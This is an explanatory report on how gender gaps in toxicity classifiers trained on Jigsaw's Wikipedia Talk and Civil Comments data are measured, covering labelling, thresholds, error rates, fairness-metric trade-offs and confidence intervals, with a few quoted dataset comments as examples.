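# Gender gaps in toxicity classifiers trained on the Jigsaw comment data: measuring, explaining and reducing them

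## The Jigsaw comment data and the classifiers trained on it

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how toxic people are likely to find a piece of text. A comment is usually defined as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. This definition comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that builds tools against online abuse. Jigsaw has released two large collections of comments with human judgements of their toxicity, one from the discussion pages of Wikipedia and one from the comment sections of news sites. Researchers use these collections to train classifiers and to check whether a classifier makes more mistakes on comments about some groups of people than on comments about others.

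Checks for gender gaps seem to give conflicting results. On real comments, the classifiers in the main published results wrongly flag text about men as toxic slightly more often than text about women. Yet when researchers change a comment's male words to female ones, the predicted toxicity tends to rise. These results are easier to understand if you know where the comments came from, who judged them and what question the judges answered.

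### Two collections of comments

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, built the older collection from Wikipedia's "talk" pages, where editors argue over articles and message one another. They extracted 63 million comments written between 2004 and 2015 and drew two samples. The first was random, and only 0.9% of its 37,611 comments contained a personal attack, which is very few to train a classifier on. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five from around the time of each block, and 16.9% of these contained an attack. The combined data works for training, but it is a poor guide to how common abuse is on Wikipedia because it deliberately oversamples blocked users.

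At least ten raters, hired through the crowdsourcing platform Crowdflower, judged each comment. Each rater had to get at least seven of ten test questions right, and further test questions made up a tenth of the work. The raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

That round of rating was about personal attacks. A companion release, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, covers toxicity. Crowdflower raters judged whether each of more than 100,000 comments was a toxic or a healthy contribution. This is the Wikipedia Talk data that most work on toxicity uses. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained their classifier on 127,820 talk-page comments and tested it on another 31,866, of which 9.6% were toxic.

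The newer and much larger collection takes its name from Civil Comments, a commenting plug-in for independent news sites. Users of the plug-in judged the civility of comments before these reached a moderator, according to Coral's *Civil Comments*. The company closed in December 2017 and left its public comments in an open archive. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, the comments come from about 50 English-language news sites and date from 2015 to 2017. The collection has about two million comments, with 1.8 million in the training set. They reflect the disputes and slang of news readers in the mid-2010s, and the plug-in's screening may have kept some of the worst comments out of the archive.

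### From raters' answers to a label

Jigsaw had raters judge the Civil Comments under the same guidelines it uses for Perspective API, its public service that scores text for toxicity. Raters could answer "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic" (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*). The published label is the share of raters, from 0 to 1, who answered "Toxic" or "Very Toxic" (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2020, *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*), so a "Hard to Say" lowers it as much as a "Not Toxic" does.

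Reichert and colleagues give two real examples. "Why would you assume that the nurses in this story were women?" has a label of 0.0, meaning no rater objected to it. "This bitch is nuts. Who would read a book by a woman." has a label of 0.83. The raters saw each comment alone, without the comment it answered, so they had to guess at sarcasm and the tone of the exchange.

Sources differ on how many people rated each comment. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) gives ten raters per comment and more than 100 for some. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, which covers the release of individual ratings from almost 9,000 people, gives three to ten, and up to thousands for some. The difference matters near the middle of the scale, where one person's answer can decide which side a comment falls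 on. Each answer changes the fraction by 0.1 if there are ten raters, but by a third if there are three.

For most purposes, researchers turn the fraction into a yes-or-no label by cutting it at 0.5. This loses information, because a comment that four in ten raters found toxic gets the same label as the question about nurses. Reichert and colleagues count a fraction of exactly 0.5 as toxic, while Duchêne and colleagues require more than 0.5. The difference is small but worth checking when comparing error rates between papers. The version of the Wikipedia Talk data that TensorFlow distributes includes only the majority's yes-or-no label for each comment.

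### Which comments mention women or men

To test whether a classifier treats comments about women and comments about men differently, researchers need to know which genders each comment mentions as well as whether it is toxic. Jigsaw had earlier relied on artificial sentences built from templates. For about 450,000 of the Civil Comments, it asked raters further questions, including which genders the comment referenced, with the options male, female, transgender and other gender. These answers were also turned into fractions, and researchers commonly apply the same threshold of one half. A comment is female-referenced if raters say it mentions women and male-referenced if they say it mentions men, and it can be both. Human raters also catch references that a list of words would miss, such as "same-sex marriage", which Borkan and colleagues give as an example for sexual orientation.

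The comments with identity labels are not a random sample. Borkan and colleagues preselected some of them using models built from earlier rounds of identity labelling, so that raters would see identity content often. Reichert and colleagues describe the same comments as randomly selected, but their own counts are inconsistent with this. In the training part, 46,035 of the 405,130 comments with identity labels (11.4%) are toxic at the 0.5 cut, compared with 8.0% of all training comments. A random sample of that size would be within about 0.1 percentage points of 8.0%.

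The data identifies a comment as mentioning women only if raters reviewed it, and a model helped select the comments they reviewed. If that model was better at detecting "she" than a woman's surname, the labelled comments will over-represent explicit references like "she". The remaining 1.4 million or so training comments have no identity labels. Many of them must mention women or men, so a tester who assumes that unlabelled comments mention neither will get the comparison group wrong.

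Borkan and colleagues report the following base rates, a base rate being the share of a group's comments that raters labelled toxic.

| Comments | Number | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 1,804,875 | 8.00% |
| Female-referenced | 53,429 | 13.68% |
| Male-referenced | 44,484 | 15.03% |
| Transgender-referenced | 2,499 | 21.29% |

Raters found comments about men toxic slightly more often than comments about women, by 1.35 percentage points. There are still more toxic comments about women (roughly 7,300, compared with 6,700 about men) because the collection has more comments about women overall. The difference in rates also appears when the data are divided differently. Duchêne and colleagues pool all two million comments and get toxicity rates of 13.66% for women and 15.05% for men. The test-set counts in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmark datasets that splits the identity-labelled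 comments in its own way, give 13.8% and 15.4%. All these figures come from overlapping parts of the same comment collection, so they are not evidence about other websites or other years.

Both figures are far above the 8.00% for all comments, but this is weak evidence about gender because comments that mention any identity are toxic more often. Reichert and colleagues find that 14.9% of them are toxic, against 6.8% of comments in which no rater saw an identity. Comparing women with men is more useful, though even then the base rate does not show whom a toxic comment attacks, since a comment can mention a man and insult somebody else. The figures do establish a slight statistical link between mentions of men and toxic labels. A classifier that had learnt only these base rates would score comments about men as slightly more toxic than comments about women. That fits the pattern on real comments,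 but it makes the rise in scores after a swap to female words harder to explain.

### Mentioned, author and rater

Discussions of bias often conflate three things that can matter to a comment: the gender of the people it mentions, of the person who wrote it and of the people who judged it. *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* (2023) prints this comment from the collection as an example of a non-toxic one: "I applaud your father. He was a good man!" The comment mentions a man, but a woman may have written it, and the people who judged it may have been men, women or both.

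The identity labels cover only the people mentioned in a comment, not its author or recipient, as Vasserman explains in *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides from Jigsaw. The Civil Comments archive contains no user IDs, so nobody can use it to measure whether a classifier treats female authors worse than male ones. *WILDS* presents labeling the text rather than the author as an advantage, because a site with anonymous comments can test how its classifier handles the text without knowing its authors' gender.

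Reichert and colleagues write that classifiers often censor comments by marginalised groups that refer to their own identities. That may well be true, because people presumably mention their own group more than outsiders do, but it is an inference about who wrote the comments from data on which groups the comments mention. A classifier that flagged too many comments about women would also hurt men who write about women, but not a woman who writes about zoning law.

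The gender of the raters may also affect the classifiers, through the labels. The Wikipedia Talk release includes some demographic data on its raters. Rob (2017), in a blog post on criticism of the data, discusses the complaint that 65% of them were men and that many were not native speakers of English. Whether this affected the labels has to be tested separately, but *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) notes that female raters gave lower toxicity ratings on average than male raters.

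### From score to flag

Training adjusts a classifier's internal numbers until its scores on the labelled comments come close to the labels. Wulczyn and colleagues point out that the meaning of the score therefore depends on the kind of label. A classifier trained on fractions estimates what share of raters would object to a comment, while one trained on yes-or-no labels estimates the probability that a majority would object. In their experiments on personal attacks, training on fractions worked better even for predicting the majority's judgment. For their best type of model, it raised the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless comment from 95.9% to 96.6%.

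Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold, and the software flags as toxic every comment that scores above it. Vasserman's slides show how this choice affects which harmless comments are flagged. They list three harmless sentences with the scores that a naively trained model gave them. An announcement of a gay and lesbian film festival opening that day scored 0.82, a remark that being transgender is unrelated to whom a person is attracted to scored 0.52, and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46.

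With a threshold of 0.8, the software flags only the sentence about the film festival. With the same model and a threshold of 0.5, it also flags the sentence about being transgender, and at 0.4 it flags all three.

This threshold is separate from the cut on the raters' fractions, although people often set both to 0.5. The cut determines which comments count as toxic, and the threshold determines which ones the classifier flags. The classifier makes an error when the two disagree. Flagging the question about the nurses, which no rater objected to, would be a false positive. Letting through the remark about a book by a woman, which 83% of raters found toxic, would be a false negative.

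The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it misses. Raising the threshold never increases the false positive rate and never decreases the false negative rate. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. Since 8% of the Civil Comments are toxic, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 92% of the time, with a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 100%. It would also treat women and men alike, which is one reason to look at both rates when judging a classifier's fairness.

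A classification counts as correct if it matches the majority judgment of a few paid raters. If those raters were harsher on comments about one gender, a classifier could reproduce their harshness and still have no measured error.

### Who used the classifiers

Many people first trained a classifier on this data for a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Jigsaw's first contest used the Wikipedia Talk data and drew more than 4,500 teams, according to a participant's account, *Kaggle* (2018). The second, in 2019, used Civil Comments and drew more than 3,000 teams, according to Vasserman. Entrants had to build a classifier that did well both overall and on comments about each of several identities. Only identities with more than 500 examples in the test set counted, according to the rule reproduced in Papers With Code 2's *Civil Comments*. Women and men were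 well above this threshold, but transgender people had only about 260 test comments, calculated by subtracting the training count from the pooled count of Duchêne and colleagues.

A later contest, with a deadline in January 2022, used Wikipedia comments again. Entrants had to score about 14,000 comments by how severely toxic they were, according to SJSU's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*. Jigsaw's own description of the contest, *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, suggests starting from an open-source model from the company Unitary. Academic researchers have trained everything from simple word-counting models to large pretrained language models on the same two collections.

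Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017, brought this kind of classifier to working websites. Vasserman, who led engineering on it, named the New York Times and Reddit among its users in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*. Their moderators used the scores to find comments that needed review. Nieman Lab reported that the New York Times said the tool would let it open 80% of its articles to comments, up from 10%. Discourse, which makes forum software, offered a plug-in that let administrators set one threshold for warning users before they posted and another for sending posts to moderators. By February 2021 the service was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021).

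Vasserman told Tech Brew that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used Perspective to measure how often their large language models produce toxic text, by giving a model the beginnings of sentences and scoring what it wrote next. Developers can also score their training data and remove the toxic part. A classifier's mistakes can then affect the language model as well as comment sections. Vasserman warned that heavy filtering can remove so much text about often-harassed groups that the resulting model struggles to talk about them. Researchers in the social sciences and in language technology have also relied on Perspective so heavily that *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats it as measurement infrastructure. These researchers will have to replace it when it shuts down at the end of 2026, as announced in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition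 Period*.

The harm a false positive does depends on how the classifier is used. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a classifier that scores any comment containing the word "gay" too high. If a site deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, this error makes it harder to discuss gay people. If moderators instead read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing the word may appear sooner and other comments later. If the moderators publish all the comments in one batch, the error may make no difference.

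## Choosing the comments and computing the gender gap

To test a toxicity classifier for a gender gap, a tester compares its decisions on comments that mention women with its decisions on comments that mention men. The tester must first choose which comments go into each group and which rates to compare. Published tests on Civil Comments made these choices differently enough to change the result. Below, a gap is the rate for comments that mention women minus the rate for comments that mention men. A negative gap in false positive rates therefore means that the classifier more often wrongly flags comments that mention men.

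### How many raters must agree on the gender

TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators Example Colab*, a tutorial on testing classifiers across groups, drops a gender tag if its score is below 0.5, that is, if fewer than half of the raters saw a reference to that gender. If all raters tagged a comment as female and 30% also tagged it as male, it counts as female-referenced only. *Same Same, But Different* (Gupta, Lee and colleagues, 2023) similarly requires more than half of the raters to agree.

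*Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) uses a stricter rule. It assigns each comment to the gender with the higher tag and keeps the comment only if the two tags differ by more than 0.5.

| Female tag | Male tag | If tags of 0.5 or more count | If tags must differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3 | Female | Female |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Female | Dropped |
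| 0.9 | 0.8 | Both | Dropped |

Any comment that passes the stricter rule has one tag above 0.5 and the other below it, so it also counts as mentioning exactly one gender under the looser rule.

Raters probably agree most about comments with explicit words such as "she", and less about comments that identify a woman only by her surname or job. If so, a strict rule, which requires high agreement, over-represents explicit mentions in the test. Chen and colleagues found that the observed gap in flag rates varied with how much raters agreed on the gender, so it is worth computing the gap under both a loose and a strict rule before relying on it.

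### Comments that mention both women and men

Gupta and colleagues count 48,588 comments that mention women or men in the training part of the WILDS data. Of these, 22,149 mention only women, 15,305 mention only men and 11,134 mention both. Comments that mention both make up a third of all comments that mention women and 42% of all comments that mention men.

Keeping comments that mention both genders in both groups makes sense if the question is how the classifier treats every comment that mentions a woman. But an error on a shared comment raises both groups' error rates, so shared comments tend to make the gap look smaller than it is. Dropping them gives a cleaner contrast but loses 23% of the comments, presumably including many about marriage, divorce or harassment. Assigning each one to the group with the stronger tag keeps more data, but when the tags are 0.9 and 0.8, a single rater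 may determine the assignment. The minimum difference that Chen and colleagues require removes such cases.

These choices also change the base rates. The rates below come from the papers' own counts. The last row uses Chen and colleagues' counts of 2,504 toxic comments among 24,969 about women and 2,123 among 17,554 about men.

| Selection rule | Female base rate | Male base rate | Difference (points) |
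|---|---|---|---|
| More than half agree, shared comments kept (Gupta and colleagues) | 13.7% | 14.9% | −1.2 |
| More than half agree, shared comments dropped (Gupta and colleagues) | 14.3% | 16.6% | −2.3 |
| Tags differ by more than 0.5 (Chen and colleagues) | 10.0% | 12.1% | −2.1 |

Dropping the shared comments raises both base rates, because only 12.6% of them are toxic. It also nearly doubles the difference between women and men. Chen and colleagues' rule also drops the shared comments, but its base rates are much lower.

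The fall is probably due mainly to the toxicity label. Chen and colleagues count a comment as toxic only if its toxicity fraction is above 0.5, whereas the other rates match those obtained when exactly 0.5 also counts as toxic. The stricter gender rule removes too few comments to explain the fall. If the proportions in the WILDS data also hold in the original training file, the rule removes about one in eight of the comments that mention only women, and around 45% of the removed comments would have to be toxic to produce the fall.

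The test comments must also be new to the classifier. The WILDS test set combines the articles in the original test file with twice as many from the original training file. The comments on two thirds of its articles were therefore used to train any classifier built from the original training file, like those in the 2019 Kaggle contest. Such a classifier's error rates on those comments will probably look too low.

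### Groups too small to compare

Comments about transgender people are so rare that many researchers leave them out. Chen and colleagues use only the female and male tags, as do Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025) in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*. *WILDS* instead combined the tags for transgender, other gender and minority sexual orientations into one LGBTQ group. Every group in its test set then had at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic comments.

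The merged group is big enough to measure, but it mostly reflects comments about gay people. Borkan and colleagues count 10,997 comments that mention homosexuality, more than four times as many as mention transgender people. A classifier could therefore do well on the merged group but badly on comments about transgender people. Reporting the smaller group separately, with an uncertainty interval around each rate, avoids hiding this problem, even if the intervals are too wide to support firm conclusions. The tester should also state whether a comment that mentions both women and transgender people stays in the female group.

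### Four gaps at one threshold

After the tester fixes the groups and a threshold, each comment in a group falls into one of four categories. The classifier either flags a toxic comment (a true positive, TP) or misses it (a false negative, FN), and either flags a non-toxic comment (a false positive, FP) or lets it through (a true negative, TN). The tester counts the comments in each category, uses the counts to compute a rate for each group, and subtracts the male rate from the female rate.

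| Rate | Formula for each group |
|---|---|
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) |

The flag rate is the only one of these measures that needs no toxicity labels, so a site can compute it on new comments as they arrive. But it mixes the classifier's errors with the base rates of toxicity. As Chen and colleagues point out, even a perfect classifier would have a gap in flag rates if comments about one group were toxic more often. On their data, such a classifier would flag 10.0% of comments about women and 12.1% of those about men.

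A tester needs both the false positive rate and the false negative rate. The false positive rate matters most to people who want to discuss women or men without being censored, but it leaves out toxic comments. The false negative rate covers only toxic comments, so a classifier that flagged everything would have no gender gap in that rate.

Papers often report the detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate. Chen and colleagues report a "true positive rate" gap for the toxic class and another for the non-toxic class. Reversing the sign of the first gives the gap in false negative rates, and reversing the sign of the second gives the gap in false positive rates.

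Accuracy combines the two kinds of error, so opposite gender gaps in them can cancel. With Borkan and colleagues' base rates of 13.68% for women and 15.03% for men, a classifier could wrongly flag 10% of non-toxic comments about women and miss 25% of the toxic ones, while both figures were 12% for men. Its accuracy would still be almost the same, at 87.9% for women and 88.0% for men. Accuracy also depends on the base rates. A classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 86.3% of the comments about women and 85.0% of those about men, a gap of 1.3 points.

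Absolute differences are a poor way to measure the gender gap because they hide its direction, and much of the puzzle is that the direction changes from one test to another. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, sort 22 published measures by their formulas and find that the most common comparison between two groups is a difference, often an absolute one. Dixon and colleagues, for example, add up absolute differences over many identity terms. Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues start from a measure that subtracts the smaller group's accuracy from the larger group's, assuming that the larger group does better. They treat the negative results that occur when it doesn't as a defect, and replace the measure with a squared difference, which also removes the sign.

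A few of the 22 measures use ratios instead of differences. Error rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point, but one is twice the other. Publishing both groups' rates lets readers compute either comparison.

### A classifier with equal error rates

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of non-toxic comments and catches 75% of toxic ones, whether the comments are about women or men. On 10,000 comments about women and 10,000 about men, with the base rates from Borkan and colleagues, it would produce these results.

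| | Female-referenced | Male-referenced |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1,368 | 1,503 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 1,026 | 1,127 |
| Non-toxic comments | 8,632 | 8,497 |
| Non-toxic comments flagged | 863 | 850 |
| Flag rate | 18.9% | 19.8% |
| Precision | 54.3% | 57.0% |
| Accuracy | 87.9% | 87.7% |

The classifier has the same error rates for comments about men and comments about women, but it seems harsher on comments about men when we compare flag rates. It seems harsher on comments about women when we compare precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, because a larger share of its flags on them are wrong.

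When the error rates are equal for women and men, the gap in flag rates is the detection rate minus the false positive rate, multiplied by the difference in base rates. Here that is 0.65 × −1.35, or −0.9 points. With the base rates in Chen and colleagues' selection of comments, the same classifier would have a gap about 1.5 times as large, at −1.3 points, and its precision would be 45.5% for women and 50.8% for men.

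### Why the measures conflict

The example is an instance of a general conflict. Write *b* for a group's base rate, *T* for the detection rate and *F* for the false positive rate. Then a share *bT* of the group's comments is toxic and flagged, and a share (1 − *b*)*F* is non-toxic and flagged. The number of correct flags for each wrong one is

*bT* / ((1 − *b*)*F*) = (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × (*T* / *F*)

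In the example, *T*/*F* is 7.5 for both groups. The other factor is 0.158 for women and 0.177 for men, which gives 1.19 correct flags for each wrong one on comments about women and 1.33 on comments about men. When *T* and *F* are the same for both groups, these ratios match only if the base rates do, so groups with different base rates cannot have equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal precision all at once. The exceptions are a classifier that never flags a harmless comment, which has 100% precision for everyone, and one that flags only harmless comments. Chen and colleagues trace the general result to Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and to Alexandra Chouldechova.

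The conflict is small on this data because the base rates are close, but the gaps testers are trying to measure are also small. If the detection rate is held at 75% for both groups and the false positive rate for men at 10%, the false positive rate for women depends on what the tester wants to equalise.

| What is equal for both groups | False positive rate, women | Gap (points) | Flag rate, women | Precision, women |
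|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 11.0% | +1.0 | 19.8% | 51.9% |
| False positive rate | 10.0% | 0.0 | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Precision | 9.0% | −1.0 | 18.0% | 57.0% |

A classifier that is perfectly fair by another standard can therefore have a false positive gap of about one point in either direction. If a classifier wrongly flags comments about men slightly more often, this may only mean that its flags are about equally reliable for both genders.

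The right measure depends on what happens to flagged comments. If a site deletes them automatically, the false positive rate for each gender is the chance that a harmless comment about that gender is deleted. If moderators review them, precision determines how much of their time goes on harmless comments. *WILDS* also points out that equal error rates don't guarantee equal treatment, because comments about one group can be noisier or more difficult than comments about another. If more of the comments about men are borderline, for example, an unbiased classifier may make more mistakes on them.

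### Measures that need no threshold

All the rates so far depend on the threshold, and changing it can reverse the gap. Suppose 20% of non-toxic comments about women score above 0.5 and 2% score above 0.8, while for men the figures are 15% and 5%. The gap in false positive rates (women minus men) is then +5 percentage points at a threshold of 0.5 and −3 at 0.8. A paper that reported the gap at only one of these thresholds would give a misleading picture of the classifier.

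One response is to compare the scores themselves, usually with the AUC ("area under the curve"). The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves across the whole scale. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. If two toxic comments score 0.5 and 0.9, and three non-toxic ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, then five of the six possible pairs are in the right order (all but 0.5 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

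Borkan and colleagues build on this idea with a set of measures that compare a group, such as female-referenced comments, with a "background" of all other comments.

- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and non-toxic comments within the group.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with non-toxic comments about the group. A low value means that harmless comments about the group often outscore toxic comments about other things, so they are likely to become false positives.
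- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares non-toxic background comments with toxic comments about the group. A low value points to false negatives.
- **Average Equality Gap** compares like with like: the group's toxic comments with toxic background comments, or non-toxic with non-toxic. It equals one half minus the probability that the background comment scores higher. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means that comments about the group tend to score higher.

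A small made-up example shows why one AUC is not enough.

| | Non-toxic scores | Toxic scores |
|---|---|---|
| Background comments | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.7 |
| Comments about women | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.9 |

The AUC over all eight comments is 0.94, and both subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC for women are 1.0. But BPSN AUC is only 0.75, because one harmless comment about women (scored 0.6) outscores a toxic background comment (0.5). Both Average Equality Gaps are 0.5, the maximum. A threshold between 0.4 and 0.5 would work for the background and one between 0.6 and 0.8 would work for women, but no single threshold works for both. *WILDS* rejects subgroup AUC because it implicitly assumes that a site can set a separate threshold for each group.

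Borkan and colleagues simulate several faults to find out which measures detect them.

| Simulated fault in the group's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Equality gap, toxic | Equality gap, non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too high | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much too high | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Much too low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Toxic and non-toxic too close together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
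| Too spread out, without overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Too spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

In the first row, only the Average Equality Gap changes clearly. The shift does no harm if the site picks a threshold that separates toxic from non-toxic comments in both groups, but it could do a lot of harm if the threshold is badly placed. In the fifth row, none of the measures shows the fault. The Average Equality Gap also averages over thresholds, so a gap that favours women at low thresholds and men at high ones can cancel out.

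None of these measures depends on the share of a group's comments that are toxic, so a difference in base rates cannot create a gap by itself, the way it does with flag rates and precision. Borkan and colleagues also define the Average Equality Gap as an area between two curves, but that formula gives the opposite sign to the definition above. Their results fit the definition above, not the formula. So it is worth testing any implementation on a case where the answer is obvious, such as the example with eight comments.

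The choice of background also matters. Most comments mention neither women nor men, so comparing each gender with all other comments doesn't directly measure the difference between the two. If a classifier gave high scores to harmless comments about any person, BPSN AUC would be low for both women and men even with no gender gap. Czarnowska and colleagues distinguish measures that compare groups with each other from measures that compare a group with a background, and note that one group can serve as the background for another. To measure the gender gap, a tester can drop the comments that mention both genders and use male-referenced comments as the background for female-referenced ones.

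### Which thresholds to report

The threshold-free measures help show how the scores differ, but a classifier affects people at the particular thresholds where a site acts on comments. A test should therefore measure the gap at every threshold in use. Discourse's plug-in, for example, allowed a site to warn writers at one score and alert moderators at another. If the classifier is not yet in use, a curve of each group's error rates across all thresholds is better than a single figure at 0.5. TensorFlow's Fairness Indicators tool can evaluate a classifier at several thresholds and give confidence intervals.

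If the headline gap is measured at a single threshold, the tester should choose that threshold on separate validation data before looking at the test results. Otherwise the tester could easily pick, even unintentionally, a threshold where the gap happens to be small.

Comparing two classifiers at the same threshold can also mislead, because a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in both. If one classifier flags 20% of all comments at that threshold and the other flags 5%, the second will usually have a smaller gap in false positive rates just because it makes fewer false positives. Setting each classifier's threshold so that both have the same overall false positive rate makes the comparison fairer.

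### Putting a confidence interval on a gap

A gap measured on a few thousand comments would come out differently on a different few thousand. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) cites work which found that conclusions about fairness can flip under ordinary sampling fluctuation. For large groups, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference between two rates is

gap ± 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

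where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of comments behind them. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, prove that this kind of approximation works for flag-rate gaps in large samples and extend it to other measures. The numbers *n*₁ and *n*₂ are easy to get wrong. For a false positive rate they count only the non-toxic comments, and for a false negative rate only the toxic ones.

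The WILDS test set has 14,179 non-toxic and 2,270 toxic comments about women, and 12,092 non-toxic and 2,203 toxic comments about men. Chen and colleagues test on only 5,448 comments. If these have the same proportions as their training data, about 320 are toxic comments about women and 270 are toxic comments about men. The intervals below are calculated for a false positive rate of around 10% and a false negative rate of around 25%.

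| Test set | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| WILDS | ± 0.7 points | ± 2.5 points |
| Chen and colleagues | ± 1.7 points | ± 7.0 points |

With the smaller test set, a tester could not distinguish a one-point gap in false positive rates from zero. The false negative rate is harder to measure in either set because toxic comments are scarce. Narrowing its confidence interval to one point either way would require about 14,400 toxic comments about each gender. The whole training file has roughly 7,300 about women and 6,700 about men, too few to show whether a small gap in false negative rates exists.

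The formula assumes that the two groups are separate samples. If comments that mention both genders stay in both groups, errors on them partly cancel in the difference, and the formula gives too wide an interval. The bootstrap avoids this problem. The tester draws a new sample of the same size from the test comments, with replacement, so some comments appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the gap, repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applies this method to 1,000 test documents, with 10,000 repetitions. For news comments, it may be safer to draw whole articles with all their comments, because comments on one article are likely to share a subject and a tone.

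Neither method captures the variation between training runs. Training the same model again with different random starting values produces slightly different errors. The study of legal documents repeated its training five times. In one comparison, the interval for a change in the flag-rate gap included zero in three runs and excluded it in the other two, so a single run could have supported either conclusion. Chen and colleagues average their toxicity results over five runs, as does *WILDS*.

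*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that bootstrap intervals become unreliable when samples are extremely small. For a gap in flag rates, Ferrara and colleagues count the flagged and unflagged comments inside and outside the group, and use the usual formula only if all four counts are at least 30. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method. It first assumes that every division of comments among the four categories is equally likely, then updates this assumption with the actual counts and draws many plausible sets of rates. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting gaps.

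This matters for the roughly 260 transgender-referenced comments in the original test file. At the group's base rate of 21.29%, about 55 of them would be toxic. A classifier with the error rates from the worked example would flag about 62 comments, which is enough to use the usual formula. But it would miss only about 14 of the toxic ones, so we need the Bayesian method for the false negative rate. Even with the usual formula, that rate would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

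Some groups are too small for any method to show a statistically significant disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if 30% of people overall get the unfavourable decision, at least six members of a group of ten must get it for the difference to be significant. If 90% of people overall get it, a group with fewer than 35 members can't show a significant disadvantage even if every member gets it.

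Absolute gaps need special caution because sampling error can inflate them. Without the sign, random errors in opposite directions no longer cancel, so even if the true gap in false positive rates were zero, the absolute gap on the WILDS test set would average about 0.3 points. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites evidence that sampling variability can inflate summaries of disparity, and that correcting the inflated estimate does not necessarily fix its bootstrap interval.

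Testing many groups, measures and thresholds also produces false alarms. If ten independent gaps are all truly zero, there is about a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero. It helps to decide in advance which gap is the main result and to treat the others as exploratory.

An interval that includes zero can also include large gaps if it is wide, so it does not prove that the classifier treats women and men alike. Even when the interval excludes zero, the gap may be too small to be worth fixing. The tester can judge this more easily by converting the gap into comments. At the base rates above, one extra percentage point on the false positive rate for women means 86 more harmless comments flagged in every 10,000 that mention women.

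## Error rates measured on real comments

The main published error rates by gender come from *WILDS*, which tested a classifier on 133,782 unaltered Civil Comments. The classifier wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless comments about men and 10.0% of those about women. This gap is small but probably real. False positive rates were much higher for comments about race, Islam and LGBTQ people than for comments about either gender. The results date from 2020, so they describe an older generation of models.

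### Women and men in the WILDS test

The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model pretrained on general text, on 269,038 labelled comments. After ordinary training, it classified 92.2% of the test comments correctly, but it caught only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention a religion other than Christianity or Islam.

They therefore also used group DRO, a training method that puts more weight on whichever group the model handles worst. The two groups were toxic and non-toxic comments, so the method did not account for gender. Overall accuracy fell to 90.2%, while accuracy on the worst combination of identity and label rose from 56.0% to 69.1%.

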